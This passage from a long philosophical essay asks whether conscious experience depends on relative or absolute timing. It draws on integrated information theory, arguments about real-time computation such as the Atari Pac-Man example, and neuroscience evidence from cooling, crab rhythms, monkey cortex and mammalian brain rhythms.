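Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and colleagues showed in *Can the macro beat the micro?* (2016) that φ can be higher for coarse units than for the fine units that compose them. The current method comes from *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026). It starts with micro units, the finest parts that anyone can manipulate and observe, and micro updates, the smallest steps in which those parts change. A macro unit combines several micro units, several successive updates, or both. Its update grain, τ, is the number of micro updates it spans. The macro unit has two states, and a rule assigns each possible sequence of τ micro states to one of them.

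Testing a proposed set of macro units takes four steps:

1. Replace certain connections between micro units with noise, so that no influence counts twice.
2. Multiply the probabilities of single updates to get the probability of each sequence of τ updates.
3. Allow for the parts outside the system, given their current state and the states they could have been in before.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the sequences that produce the same macro state.

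The result is a new table in which each step covers τ micro updates. The researcher calculates φ from this table in the usual way, then repeats the process for other groupings and values of τ.

The drawback of a longer grain is that noise accumulates. Suppose a single unit has a 0.9 probability of keeping its state at each update. The probability of finding it in its original state is 0.82 after two updates (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and about 0.55 after ten, which is close to chance. Marshall and colleagues point out that for this reason the φ of a lone micro unit can never peak at a longer grain.

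A longer grain can still have the most integrated information if influences take more than one update to arrive. One of Marshall and colleagues' examples has eight micro units in two mirror-image halves. In the left half, units A and B tend to copy unit G on the right, and unit C tends to switch on if A or B is on. G depends on C in the same indirect way. A signal from G therefore needs two updates to reach C, so a table that covers only one update leaves out most of the influence between the two halves.

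The highest φ among all the systems made of micro units was 0.135. The researchers then treated each half as one macro unit, whose state depended on C or G over two updates. The two macro units largely copied each other, and φ rose to 1.118. This rules out all the micro systems as the conscious one. It doesn't prove that two updates is the best grain, because the researchers didn't try every alternative. It also doesn't isolate the effect of duration, because they changed the size of the units as well.

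The number of alternatives quickly becomes too large to try them all. There are 14 rules for assigning macro states to two units over one update, but about 10^77 for four units over two updates, so nobody can do this calculation for a brain.

### The estimate for human brains

Tononi and Koch suggested in 2014 that the relevant units in the human brain are probably neurons over about 100 milliseconds, rather than molecules over nanoseconds. Northoff and Zilio (2022), in *From Shorter to Longer Timescales*, give the theory's estimate as 100 to 300 milliseconds. They say this estimate comes from the apparent length of a single experience, since nobody seems to have experiences that last a microsecond or several minutes. The theory equates the grain of experience with the grain of maximum φ, so it predicts that the causal power of the brain's conscious part peaks at a timescale in that range.

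The number therefore comes from introspection and experiments on perception, not from a calculation of φ, and it has already changed. Marshall and colleagues now suggest about 30 milliseconds, on the assumption that the units are minicolumns, narrow columns of cortex with roughly a hundred neurons each. People tend to perceive successive stimuli as simultaneous when they are less than about 30 milliseconds apart. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) also revises the formula for φ to require that a system provide itself with a range of alternative states. A revision of this kind could change which grain has the highest φ in a particular system.

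Northoff and Zilio accept that inputs are combined into a single content, such as the sight of a blue book, over 100 to 300 milliseconds. They object that people also connect contents with one another over periods of up to about three seconds, and experience the contents and their connections within a longer stream. For example, someone who hears that the mouse in an office is "broken" pictures a device, but someone who hears that it is "dead" pictures an animal. On their reading, integrated information theory treats experience as a film whose frames follow one another without being integrated. They propose that the contents are connected by slow brain activity already under way when a stimulus arrives, which is central to the temporo-spatial theory.

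Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) offer a partial answer in *Why does time feel the way it does?* They argue that a physical state lasting 30 milliseconds can support an experience of a much longer stretch of events. Their model is a row of seven units, each connected to its neighbours with a strength of 0.6 on one side and 0.1 on the other. A delay line feeds the row, so that one end holds the latest sound and the other the oldest. Each state lasts about 30 milliseconds, but the row holds traces of the past 210 milliseconds, so two notes and the silence between them can be present together, in order.

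The lopsided connections give the row's causes and effects a direction, and the researchers identify this direction with the feeling that time flows. They write that "time is a structure, not a process". *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) restates this account and adds that time would feel fragmented if neighbouring moments didn't fuse into longer ones.

A row of a hundred units could hold three seconds at the same grain, enough for a short sentence like the one about the mouse. Comolatti and colleagues also suggest that feedback from higher brain regions can alter the units at the older end, which would explain how a late word affects the experience of an earlier one. The idea that the brain contains such rows and uses them this way is still a conjecture.

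The film comparison fits the older version of the theory better. In 2014, Tononi and Koch thought that successive experiences probably had to occupy separate windows of time, like snapshots. Under the 2026 rules, a macro unit's state depends on the last τ micro updates and can change at each one, so successive windows overlap. In the theory, the stream of experience beyond the present moment is still only a succession of states. This is a gap if a whole minute of experience is unified, but not if people merely remember the earlier part of the minute.

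### A fast brain and a fast device

The update grain is measured in micro updates rather than seconds. Marshall and colleagues avoid the phrase "over time" because they don't assume that space and time are fundamental. If every process in a physical brain ran a thousand times faster, each step would take a thousandth of the time, but the table of probabilities would stay the same. The same grouping would therefore have the highest φ, with the same value. A grain of 30 milliseconds would become 30 microseconds, and the range of 100 to 300 milliseconds would become 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds.

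The contents of experience would also carry over. Comolatti and colleagues define the duration of a moment within experience as the number of shortest moments it includes, so a moment that includes seven of them would keep the same duration.

The outcome is less certain for an electronic copy. If its circuits affect one another as the brain's neurons do, its φ at the level of neurons is the same as the brain's, because the calculation at that level uses only the table for the macro units. But the circuits also contain transistors and capacitors, and some grouping of these over shorter steps might have a higher φ. The device's grain would then differ from the brain's, and so would its experience, if it had much. Accelerated analogue chips, in which each neuron has its own circuit, come closest to the right design, though nobody has shown which grain would have the highest φ on a brain-sized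 one.

Tononi and Koch see no reason why neuromorphic hardware, which copies the brain's structure physically instead of in software, could not one day approach a human level of consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) also accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious as we are. The device wouldn't need to keep pace with its surroundings, because on this theory experience gets its meaning from relations inside the system. For example, Tononi and Koch say that a particular actress is as meaningful in a dream as on a screen.

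### Why a simulation doesn't inherit the brain's grain

So far the theory is close to the relative-timing view. It differs on simulations run on ordinary computers, because it requires the relative timing to belong to real physical causes. Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. Under the theory, one has to analyse the computer's physical components to find out whether it is conscious.

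They suspect that these would form many tiny systems with little Φ, because each component exchanges signals with only a few others. Those systems would exist at the timescale of the hardware clock. One tick of a 3-gigahertz clock lasts a third of a nanosecond, so 30 milliseconds contain 90 million ticks. Slowing the simulation from s = 10 to s = 0.1 by giving it a smaller share of the processor's time would make the simulated brain's windows a hundred times longer in clock time. But the processor would still tick at the same rate, so on this theory the simulation's speed factor doesn't affect whether the computer is conscious.

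| System | Components to analyse | Expected grain |
|---|---|---|
| Living brain | Neurons or minicolumns | 30 to 300 ms |
| Physical copy at s = 1,000 | Circuits that act as neurons or minicolumns | 0.03 to 0.3 ms, unless another grain has higher φ |
| Digital simulation at s = 1 | Transistors | Around one clock tick |
| Digital simulation at s = 1,000 on the same kind of processor | Transistors | Around one clock tick |

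Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested this reasoning on systems small enough to analyse in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. They designed a basic stored-program computer out of simple on/off units and had it simulate another system of such units, matching its function in every respect. According to the theory, the two didn't have the same experience, whatever the simulated system did. They are more cautious about brains, concluding that a computer could possibly simulate our neurons without having our experience.

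Someone might try to recover the brain's causal structure from the computer by grouping transistors over 90 million ticks into macro units that behave like minicolumns. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) showed in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* that defining units by their inputs and outputs, and ignoring their inner workings, can raise a system's Φ.

The 2026 rules make this much harder. A macro unit must have a higher φ than any smaller system within it, and no micro unit can belong to two macro units. In an ordinary computer, the same arithmetic circuits update one simulated neuron after another, so the neurons don't have separate sets of transistors. A digital machine that gave each simulated neuron its own circuit would avoid this sharing, but its φ would be unknown until someone calculated it.

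### The functionalist objection

Suppose a neuromorphic device and an ordinary computer both run the same brain at s = 1,000. They receive the same inputs, pass through corresponding neural states in the same order and describe their experiences in the same words. If Tononi and Koch are right, the device may have a rich experience while the computer has next to none. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) emphasises that the computer would have next to none whatever program it ran, including a flawless simulation of a human brain. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, identifies the same contrast between the two systems. For a functionalist, this means that consciousness depends on a hardware difference that doesn't affect anything the two systems think or say.

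Defenders of the theory accept the consequence. *What we are is more than what we do* summarises their view that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing". They don't favour living tissue, and *AI and Consciousness* describes the theory as potentially very liberal about machines, because engineers could design one with as much consciousness as they liked. Tononi and Koch attribute a minimal experience even to a light sensor connected to one bit of memory.

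They also have an answer to the complaint that a sudden loss of experience would be arbitrary. They expect that gradually weakening the 200 million fibres that join the two halves of the brain would turn one mind into two at a precise point, when the φ of the whole fell below that of each half. A person whose neurons were replaced one by one by simulated neurons on a shared processor could cross a similar threshold. The loss of experience would then have a cause, even though the person's reports would not change.

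The comparison with a star is weaker. A simulated star has no gravity, but a simulated calculator really does add, and the dispute is over whether experience is more like gravity or more like addition. The magnetic-pulse experiments that Tononi and Koch cite as evidence don't settle this. They measure how far the cortex's response can be compressed, not φ itself. Functionalists can explain equally well why the response is simpler in deep sleep and under some anaesthetics, because these states also change how the brain's parts affect one another.

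Tononi and Koch propose to test the theory on people first and then extrapolate to machines, as physicists predicted black holes from general relativity before anyone had observed one. Astronomers could eventually check that prediction, but a simulated brain's reports can't provide a similar check. Confidence in what the theory implies about a simulated brain can therefore come only from the theory's success with living brains and from its assumptions about experience.

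## Whether timing can be part of a computation

Tononi and Koch think consciousness depends on the hardware. Many functionalists think it depends on the program, because they think the mind is a computation. The usual definition of a computation doesn't specify how long its steps take, so on that definition a simulation's speed can't matter. The disagreement between supporters of the relative-timing and physical-duration views therefore starts with what a computation is.

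### Order without duration

In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract computer with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a table of rules. A configuration records everything about the machine at one moment: the symbols on the tape, the position of the head and the machine's internal state. The rules turn each configuration into the next, so a complete run is an ordered list of configurations, with no durations. In *The Place of Time in Cognition*, Weiskopf (2004) writes that "Turing Machine time is just order" and points out that it makes no sense to ask how long a Turing machine spent in state 209, or what it was doing between steps 54 and 55.

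If the mind is a computation in this sense, two machines that go through the same list have the same mind, even if one takes a second and the other a year. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended a version of this claim about thinking. A particular act of dividing 256 by 16 has a duration, just as it has a location in someone's head, but he denied that duration is a property of that type of mental event, even if every possible thinker took the same time over it. On his account, reaction times are clues to which method a person is using, because a method with more steps usually takes longer.

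The computer scientist Allen Newell also used timing as a clue. His "real-time constraint" limits how many operations in a row the brain can use to produce a simple action, given how long neurons take. If an elementary neural operation takes 10 milliseconds and a person reacts in half a second, the brain can't have performed more than 50 such operations in a row. In a simulation at s = 10, the operation takes 1 millisecond and the reaction takes 50 milliseconds, so the limit is still 50 operations.

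### The dynamical challenge

Tim van Gelder and Robert Port agreed in 1995 that Turing-style computation leaves out time, but they drew the opposite conclusion. In their view, cognition always unfolds in real time, so it isn't this kind of computation. They wanted psychologists to instead use differential equations, which describe how a system changes from instant to instant.

Scott Kelso's experiments on finger movements are a standard example. People move both index fingers back and forth in time with a metronome. At low rates they can keep the fingers either in step or exactly out of step, but above a certain rate they suddenly switch to one preferred pattern. Kelso's equations reproduce this switch when he increases the parameter for movement rate. The equations don't include any symbol inside the person that represents the rate or triggers the change.

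One of the two claims Weiskopf finds in van Gelder and Port's premise is that a thinker is in a different cognitive state at practically every instant. He objects that constant physical changes, such as chemicals drifting across synapses and muscle fibres contracting, need not alter what anyone is thinking. Van Gelder and Port's example is tennis, which they think requires a continuum of inner states. Weiskopf replies that a player only has to distinguish the ball's positions finely enough to hit it.

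The other claim is that timing affects how well a cognitive system works. A listener, for example, has to make sense of one sentence before the next arrives. Weiskopf accepts this, but he doesn't think a theory of an organism's thoughts has to include everything that affects its success. A theorist can always add assumptions to a symbolic model about how long each basic operation takes. Critics call such assumptions arbitrary, but Decision Field Theory, a dynamical model that van Gelder praised, needs them too. Its parameter h stands for the time a person spends on each comparison between options, and its designers chose the value that best fitted their data.

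Piccinini, in *The Resilience of Computationalism* (2010), argues that some descriptions of computations leave out time, but the computations themselves do not. Differential equations leave out real time in the same way. Until someone specifies the unit of time, the equation for a leaky unit with τ = 1 could describe a process that fades over a second, a nanosecond or a year. Once an engineer specifies how long a computer's steps take, its computation is as constrained by time as any other process.

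Piccinini's reply limits what the dynamical challenge can show about speed. A list of configurations gives only the order of events. A differential equation also gives their relative durations, but neither gives a number of seconds. Suppose Kelso's switch occurs at two movements per second. In a simulation of the whole person and the metronome at s = 10, the switch occurs at twenty movements per clock second, and the same equations describe it. Van Gelder and Port may be right that order isn't enough, but that is a reason to include relative timing, not clock time.

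The philosopher Andy Clark suggested a compromise in 1998. As Weiskopf reports it, the timing of brain activity could help determine what that activity represents, so a rhythm might work rather like a symbol. For instance, a spike at the peak of a rhythm could mean one thing and a spike in the trough another. Such a code would work equally well at any speed, because a uniform change of speed preserves phase. Teed Rockwell, in *Reply to Clark and Van gelder*, tentatively accepts Clark's label "dynamic computationalism" for his own view. He expects many computational terms to survive with altered meanings, as "atom" has since Dalton. Weiskopf doubts that committed dynamicists would accept the compromise, because it still treats timing as a matter of how the brain implements a computation.

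### Pac-Man on a home console

Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*, think these replies concede too much. They hold that timing is part of the task in some computations, even on an ordinary digital machine. Their example is the version of Pac-Man for the Atari 2600, a home console. Pac-Man ate round dots in the original arcade game, but he ate rectangular "wafers" on the Atari because of how a television draws a picture.

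An electron beam drew the picture line by line, taking 63.6 microseconds per line under the American television standard. The Atari had no separate memory for a finished picture, so the program had to supply each line as the beam drew it. The program drew the wafers and the walls as part of the background. But the graphics chip was designed to draw backgrounds whose right half mirrored the left, and the maze stopped being symmetrical once the player ate some of the wafers.

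The programmers solved this by changing the background in the middle of each line:

1. While the beam returned to the left edge, the program loaded the pattern for the left half.
2. The beam began to draw that half.
3. Just before the beam reached the middle of the screen, the program replaced the pattern with the one for the right half.

The processor completed only about 76 cycles per line, and it used many of them to convert the list of uneaten wafers into the form the graphics chip required. That left no time to draw round dots.

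Engineers call this real-time computing. The right answer at the wrong time counts as an error, and they classify deadlines by what happens if the system misses one. Missing a hard deadline is a total failure. With a firm deadline, an occasional miss is acceptable, but a late result is useless. With a soft deadline, a result loses value the later it arrives. The Atari's deadlines were hard, since regularly missing them made the game unplayable.

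Finishing early could be as bad as finishing late. The beam took about 19 microseconds to return and then drew for about 45, so the program had to change the pattern about 41 microseconds into the line. If it had changed the pattern after 4 microseconds, the beam would not yet have started drawing, and the wafers for the right half would have appeared on the left as well. Ritchie and Klein conclude that real-time computing requires accurate timing rather than speed.

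They also conclude that such tasks are "multiply realizable" but not "medium-independent". Many different chips could have drawn the maze, so the task doesn't require a particular material. But a computation is medium-independent only if any physical system with enough suitable states can perform it. A system that went through the right states a thousand times too slowly could not have drawn the maze. They compare this with an engine's valve lifter, which engineers can design in various ways as long as it fits the engine.

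### Objections to real-time computation

The most serious objection, suggested by Weiskopf's position, is that deadlines constrain the hardware but are not part of the computation. Ritchie and Klein reply that the slow processor and the television standard are constraints, but the deadlines these create define the task. A program that worked out the correct wafers too late would have failed to do what the programmers were trying to explain and achieve. An opponent could still say that the computation is working out which wafers remain, and that getting them on screen in time is something else. The disagreement is then partly about the word "computation", but what matters for consciousness is whether experience depends on the timing.

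Another objection is that a deadline can itself be an abstract part of the problem. The machine would then compute a pair (A, T), where A is the answer and T is the time at which it should deliver A. Computer scientists do write specifications like this. Leslie Lamport says of *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, his paper with Martín Abadi, that "Time just becomes another variable." Ritchie and Klein answer that knowing when a system should act doesn't explain how it reliably acts at that moment. They are right, but the specification can still be abstract. T also needs a clock to give it a value, and that clock could belong to a simulated television.

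Another objection is that if timing counts, then cost, size and beauty should too, since engineers care about all of them. But an adding machine can be ugly and expensive and still add correctly, whereas a late wafer is an incorrect result. Ritchie and Klein allow that size may sometimes count, because a device may have to be small enough to connect to another, but they see this as a consequence of the need for the two devices to work together reliably.

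Real-time computing is too common to dismiss as a special case. Internet routers have to synchronise with other machines, and computers inside cars and aircraft have to respond to events as they happen. Lee, in *Absolutely Positively on Time*, sees a deeper conflict with twentieth-century computer science, in whose classical theory a useful computation eventually stops with an answer. Software that controls a machine has failed if it stops. A brain is like this software in that it has to keep responding for as long as it lives.

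### Deadlines at ten times the speed

Ritchie and Klein suggest that the brain is a real-time system. If so, whether a sped-up simulation meets the brain's deadlines depends on where those deadlines come from. The Atari's 63.6-microsecond deadline came from the television. ACM Queue quotes a standard engineering dictionary in which one definition of "real time" refers to "the actual time that an external process occurs". If the speed of the external process changes, the deadline changes too.

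The table shows what happens to the Atari if an engineer speeds up the console, the television or both by a factor of ten.

| Console | Television | Time per line | Processor cycles per line | Change to the right-half pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 63.6 µs | 76 | On time |
| 10 times faster | Normal | 63.6 µs | 760 | Too early, before the beam starts drawing |
| Normal | 10 times faster | 6.36 µs | 7.6 | Too late, after six more lines have begun |
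| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 6.36 µs | 76 | On time |

When both run ten times faster, the picture is still correct, because each line's deadline is still 76 cycles, although it is a tenth as long by the clock. An ordinary person holding the joystick would find the game too fast to play, but a player whose brain and hands also ran ten times faster would notice nothing unusual. The same reasoning applies to a simulated person in a house that runs at the simulation's speed.

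Ritchie and Klein therefore give good reasons to include timing in a computation, but none to measure it in seconds. The deadlines they describe are relative to whatever a system has to interact with. Their argument supports the relative-timing view within a brain, where each region has to keep up with the others, and the world-coupling view where a brain has to deal with an environment.

Some interfaces can't speed up. *From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins* (2026) discusses models that run alongside living nervous systems and exchange signals with them. Physics and neurophysiology, rather than the programmer's choices, set the limits on delay in these models. A simulated region that replaces part of a living brain, for example, has to run at s = 1 or delay its replies, as a fast silicon neuron would. Clock time matters here only because the surrounding tissue keeps its normal speed.

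In a self-contained digital simulation, slow hardware can't make a simulated neuron miss a deadline, because the program doesn't advance model time until it has updated every neuron. On an analogue chip, signals physically travel between circuits, and one that takes too long arrives late. Someone could argue that only the chip performs a real-time task, while the digital program just keeps a record of when things should happen. This objection would apply to a digital simulation at any speed, including s = 1. It isn't obviously right, because the program's scheduling reliably determines which simulated events can influence which others, much as physical delays do on the chip.

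### From explaining cognition to consciousness

Ritchie and Klein argue about how to explain what computers and minds do, and they make no claim about experience. A tennis player who swings too late misses the ball but still sees it go past. A theorist who makes a deadline a condition of consciousness would have to show that missing it ends the experience, not just that it spoils the performance. Piccinini notes that scientists sometimes explain cognition by combining computations with conscious states, and that such explanations presuppose a separate account of how the states come to be conscious. Timing could therefore be essential to the computations but irrelevant to how the states come to be conscious.

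Dean Buonomano applies the dynamicists' reasoning to consciousness. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, he argues that consciousness, like life, unfolds in continuous time, while digital computers work in discrete, simulated time. He concludes that current digital AI can't be conscious, but he leaves open whether machines with continuous dynamics could be. His argument has the same gap as van Gelder and Port's. As Klatzmann and Doerig point out, a difference between brains and computers need not matter for consciousness.

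We could fill this gap with a theory of which features of a system consciousness depends on. *From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes five levels at which a theorist might look for these features: outward behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment. The deadline for catching a flying ball concerns the organism and its environment. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on internal causal structure can therefore agree that a brain needs good timing to catch the ball, but deny that this affects whether the brain is conscious. They may still think it matters whether signals from one brain region reach another in time.

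In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller, Aru and Simon sort fourteen challenges to digital consciousness, including the objection from physical time, by level and strength. The levels are a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm, and its physical structure. According to the weakest challenges, of degree 1, consciousness depends on something besides computation as usually defined, but these challenges don't directly rule it out in a digital machine. According to degree 2 challenges, a digital machine would have serious difficulty realising the right structure, and according to degree 3 challenges, it never could.

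They place physical time at the level of the algorithm and give it degree 1. Citing Ritchie and Klein, they say that making correct timing part of a computation breaks with the letter of computational functionalism but not its spirit. The usual definitions of computation mention only steps, but a functionalist can adopt a richer one that includes timing. A digital computer can also meet timing requirements, as the Atari did.

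They also give the example of an algorithm written out on a wall. The writing preserves the order of the steps just as a running computer does, yet the two seem to differ in an important way, partly because only the computer's steps happen in time. But the comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the marks on the wall also don't cause one another, and neither do the replayed states of a simulated mind.

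Degree 1 is the right classification for a requirement about relative timing. It is also right for the particular-durations claim, since a digital machine could in principle keep a brain's durations in seconds by running at s = 1. Degree 1 doesn't fit the claim that consciousness needs a continuous physical process. That claim is closer to the objection that consciousness requires analogue processing, which Campero and colleagues treat separately and classify as degree 3. A degree 1 objection can still count against a fast simulation, since the same program on the same computer keeps the brain's durations at s = 1 but not at s = 10.

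## Evidence from brains that run at different rates

Nobody has yet changed the speed of every process in a conscious brain by the same factor. But some processes in a nervous system often change speed when it warms or cools, when an animal times a movement, as a child grows, and when a person loses consciousness. These cases are evidence about timescale criteria only to the extent that the processes changed speed together and that anyone could tell whether experience survived.

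### Slowing a finch's song

Cooling part of a brain slows it, because cold slows chemical reactions, including those that open and close the channels in a neuron's membrane. In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) cooled HVC, a forebrain region that helps to control song, in ten zebra finches. An adult male repeats a motif that lasts half a second to a second. Each motif contains syllables of about 100 milliseconds, and the sound within a syllable can change in 10 milliseconds. If a different brain region timed each of these three levels, cooling one region would stretch only one level.

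Cooling HVC made the motif 16.9 to 44.9 percent longer, depending on the bird. Each degree of cooling stretched the detail within syllables by about 2.9 percent, the intervals between syllable starts by 3.1 percent, and the intervals between motif starts by 3.2 percent. The silent gaps stretched only slightly more than the syllables, so the song kept nearly the same proportions.

The next region in the pathway, RA, relays HVC's signals towards the vocal muscles. Cooling RA by 10 °C reduced the spontaneous firing of its neurons 2.5-fold but had no detectable effect on the song's timing, after correction for the slight cooling that reached HVC. Long and Fee suggest that neurons in HVC fire one after another like falling dominoes, and that RA follows their pace. Cooling HVC would then lengthen every step.

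The cooled birds' songs kept nearly the same acoustic structure, because the rest of the body stayed warm and the vocal organ still vibrated at its usual speed. The slowing was therefore not uniform, as it would be in a recording, which would also drop in pitch by almost a third if slowed to last 45 percent longer.

The proportions also hold only within limits. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports that in seven canaries, syllables stretched as HVC cooled by up to 5 °C, but many broke into shorter pieces with further cooling. The finches and canaries were awake throughout, but song tempo does not measure experience.

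### A crab rhythm that keeps its phases

*Cancer borealis*, a crab of the northwest Atlantic, can experience temperatures from 8 to 24 °C in a single summer day, and its nervous system has to work at all of them. In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) recorded the crab's pyloric rhythm, which controls the filtering of food in its stomach. Three groups of neurons produce the rhythm by firing in turn. When the researchers gradually warmed seven preparations of the nervous system from 7 to 23 °C, the rhythm sped up from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but each group still started and stopped firing at almost the same fraction of the cycle. The voltage traces nearly coincided when the researchers scaled the cycles to the same length.

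From the outside this looks like a uniform rescaling, but the processes underneath changed by different amounts. Biologists describe sensitivity to temperature with a number called Q₁₀, the factor by which something increases when the temperature rises by 10 °C. The Q₁₀ of the rhythm's frequency was 2.32. The voltage V across a neuron's membrane follows an equation of the form

C dV/dt = −Σ g(V − E)

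where C is the membrane's capacitance, each g is the conductance of one type of channel, and E is the voltage towards which that channel pulls the cell. For V to pass through the same values s times as fast, every conductance has to be s times as large, and the channels have to open and close s times as fast. In a uniform rescaling, all these quantities would therefore have had a Q₁₀ of 2.32.

Tang and colleagues found that each 10 °C of warming multiplied one neuron's total conductance at rest by 1.56 and the rate at which one of its potassium currents switches off by 3.78. From 7 to 23 °C, the conductance therefore doubled and the potassium current switched off about eight times as fast, while the rhythm sped up about fourfold.

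The unequal changes partly cancel out. In computer models of this neuron, firing tended to start later in the cycle as the rhythm sped up, but it shifted less when two of the neuron's currents had their measured sensitivities to temperature. Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) blocked one of these currents in real preparations, in *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response*. Some phases then shifted as the temperature rose, though they had stayed constant with the current intact.

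A rhythm's phases don't automatically stay constant as temperature changes. Tang and colleagues also built 1,270 models of a single bursting neuron and made every channel open and close twice as fast for each 10 °C of warming. Only 60.5 percent of the models kept bursting and sped up steadily over the whole temperature range. Scaling every rate in a model by the same factor would have preserved its pattern, so other properties, such as conductances, can't have scaled by that factor. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports that in a real animal, the Asian shore crab, the phases changed with temperature and the rhythm slowed down again at 28 °C.

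*Cancer borealis* also has a slower rhythm, the gastric mill rhythm, which moves the teeth inside its stomach. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* reports that the slow and fast rhythms had similar sensitivities to temperature in ten preparations warmed from 7 to 21 °C. The ratio between them therefore stayed roughly the same. Living tissue can thus preserve the kind of ratio that a criterion based on relative timing would use, even when its durations in seconds change a great deal. This doesn't show that the ratio matters for consciousness, because a stomach circuit in a dish shows no sign of being conscious.

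### Cold and awareness in people

The relative-timing view predicts that slowing every process in the brain equally could not by itself abolish consciousness. Cooling comes closest to producing this effect, and people can report what they experience as they cool.

*Accidental hypothermia–an update* describes a scheme that mountain rescuers use to judge the severity of hypothermia, partly by a person's level of consciousness. People with a core temperature of 35 to 32 °C are typically conscious and shivering. Their consciousness is impaired between 32 and 28 °C, and below 28 °C they are unconscious but still have vital signs. Tang and colleagues give 2 as a common Q₁₀ for biological processes. If this applied to the whole brain, cooling from 37 to 32 °C would slow it to about 70 percent of its normal speed, at which people are typically still conscious. Cooling to 28 °C, below which they are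 typically unconscious, would slow it to about 54 percent.

The boundaries vary a lot between people. *An evaluation of the Swiss staging model for hypothermia using hospital cases* describes an earlier analysis of published cases, in which core temperature matched the clinical stage only about half the time. Patients were generally colder than their stage predicted, so some people stay responsive at temperatures the scheme associates with unconsciousness. However, doctors may be more likely to publish such surprising cases.

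Recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) suggest that deep cold does not slow the brain uniformly. If it did, losing consciousness at half speed would count against the relative-timing view. Surgeons sometimes cool patients far below 28 °C to protect the brain while they operate on the heart. According to *Etiology of Burst Suppression EEG Patterns*, below about 24 °C the EEG often alternates between bursts of activity and near silence. With deeper cooling, the bursts get shorter and the silences get longer, whereas a uniform slowing would lengthen both. The activity eventually stops. *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals* reports that this happened at temperatures from 7 to 23 °C in different patients.

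These patients are under anaesthetic, so their recordings can't show when cold alone would end awareness. Milder cooling is also hard to interpret. The same review reports that each degree of cooling lowers the bispectral index by about 1.1 points. Anaesthetists use this 0-to-100 score to estimate from the EEG how deeply unconscious a patient is. The score relies on frequency ranges fixed in hertz, so a brain that had only slowed down could score lower without being less aware.

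### Activity that stretches to fit an interval

An awake brain can also change the speed of some of its activity from one moment to the next. In *Flexible timing by temporal scaling of cortical responses* (2018), Wang, Narain and colleagues trained two monkeys to wait either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds after a flash before moving their eyes or pressing a button. The colour of a symbol on the screen indicated which interval to produce, and the interval could change on every trial.

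The researchers recorded from 416 neurons in the medial frontal cortex, which helps to control when movements begin. Only 11 percent increased their firing linearly until the movement, as a simple timer would. The firing of the others rose, fell or peaked in many different ways. But most of these patterns had a similar shape for both intervals, stretched or compressed to fit. The whole population passed through a similar sequence of states nearly twice as slowly for the long interval as for the short one. Within a single condition, the monkeys also moved later on trials in which the sequence ran more slowly.

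The amount of stretching varied across the brain. Wang and colleagues also found it in the caudate nucleus, a deeper region that receives signals from the frontal cortex, but found much less in the part of the thalamus that sends signals back to the frontal cortex. Even in the frontal cortex, some activity changed its level instead of its speed.

A network model suggests how this could work. If X stands for the activity of all the units and A for the connections between them, a simplified version of the network obeys

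τ dX/dt = gAX

where τ is the time constant of a single unit and g is the gain, or how strongly units respond to their input. Dividing both sides by g shows that the network behaves as if its time constant were τ/g. A strong steady input pushes the units towards their maximum response, where further input has little effect, so g falls. If g drops from 1 to 0.57, the network runs 1.75 times as slowly, although no individual unit has changed speed.

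People seem to do something similar. Hassall, Harley and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal scaling of human scalp-recorded potentials*, found signals that stretched and compressed with time in EEG recordings from four tasks.

These results are awkward for any very strict timescale criterion. When the sequence in the frontal cortex slows down, it takes longer both by the clock and relative to the time constants of the neurons that produce it, yet the monkey keeps doing the task. A criterion that fixed either the sequence's duration or its ratio to those time constants would therefore classify the same alert animal differently from one trial to the next. A theorist can reply that the sequence controls a movement and that consciousness depends on other processes, but must then specify which ones.

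### Brain rhythms across species

The best biological evidence for clock time comes from comparing species. *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing* (Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer, 2013) reviews brain rhythms in mammals whose brains differ up to 17,000-fold in volume. Most rhythms have nearly the same frequency in all of them. The alpha rhythm and sleep spindles (short bursts of waves during sleep) also have similar shapes in different species.

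Larger brains need faster signals to keep the same rhythm. The two halves of a mouse's brain are 5 to 10 millimetres apart, so a signal travelling at 5 metres per second crosses between them in 1 to 2 milliseconds. In a human, the distance is 70 to 140 millimetres, and the same signal would take 14 to 28 milliseconds. One cycle of a 40-hertz rhythm lasts 25 milliseconds, so the delay could take up the whole cycle. Large brains have some very thick, well-insulated nerve fibres that shorten this delay, though evolution could have slowed the rhythm instead. The tissue that contains these long fibres takes up 6 percent of the neocortex in hedgehogs and over 40 percent in humans.

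Durations in seconds must therefore matter for something. Buzsáki and colleagues suggest several reasons, and each supports a different reading of the timescale criteria.

One reason is that neurons work within similar time limits in all mammals. A neuron adds up signals that arrive within a short window, which depends on its membrane, and connections between neurons strengthen only if the neurons fire within a limited time of each other. A rhythm that fits these limits preserves a ratio between internal processes, so if the membranes sped up tenfold, the rhythm could too.

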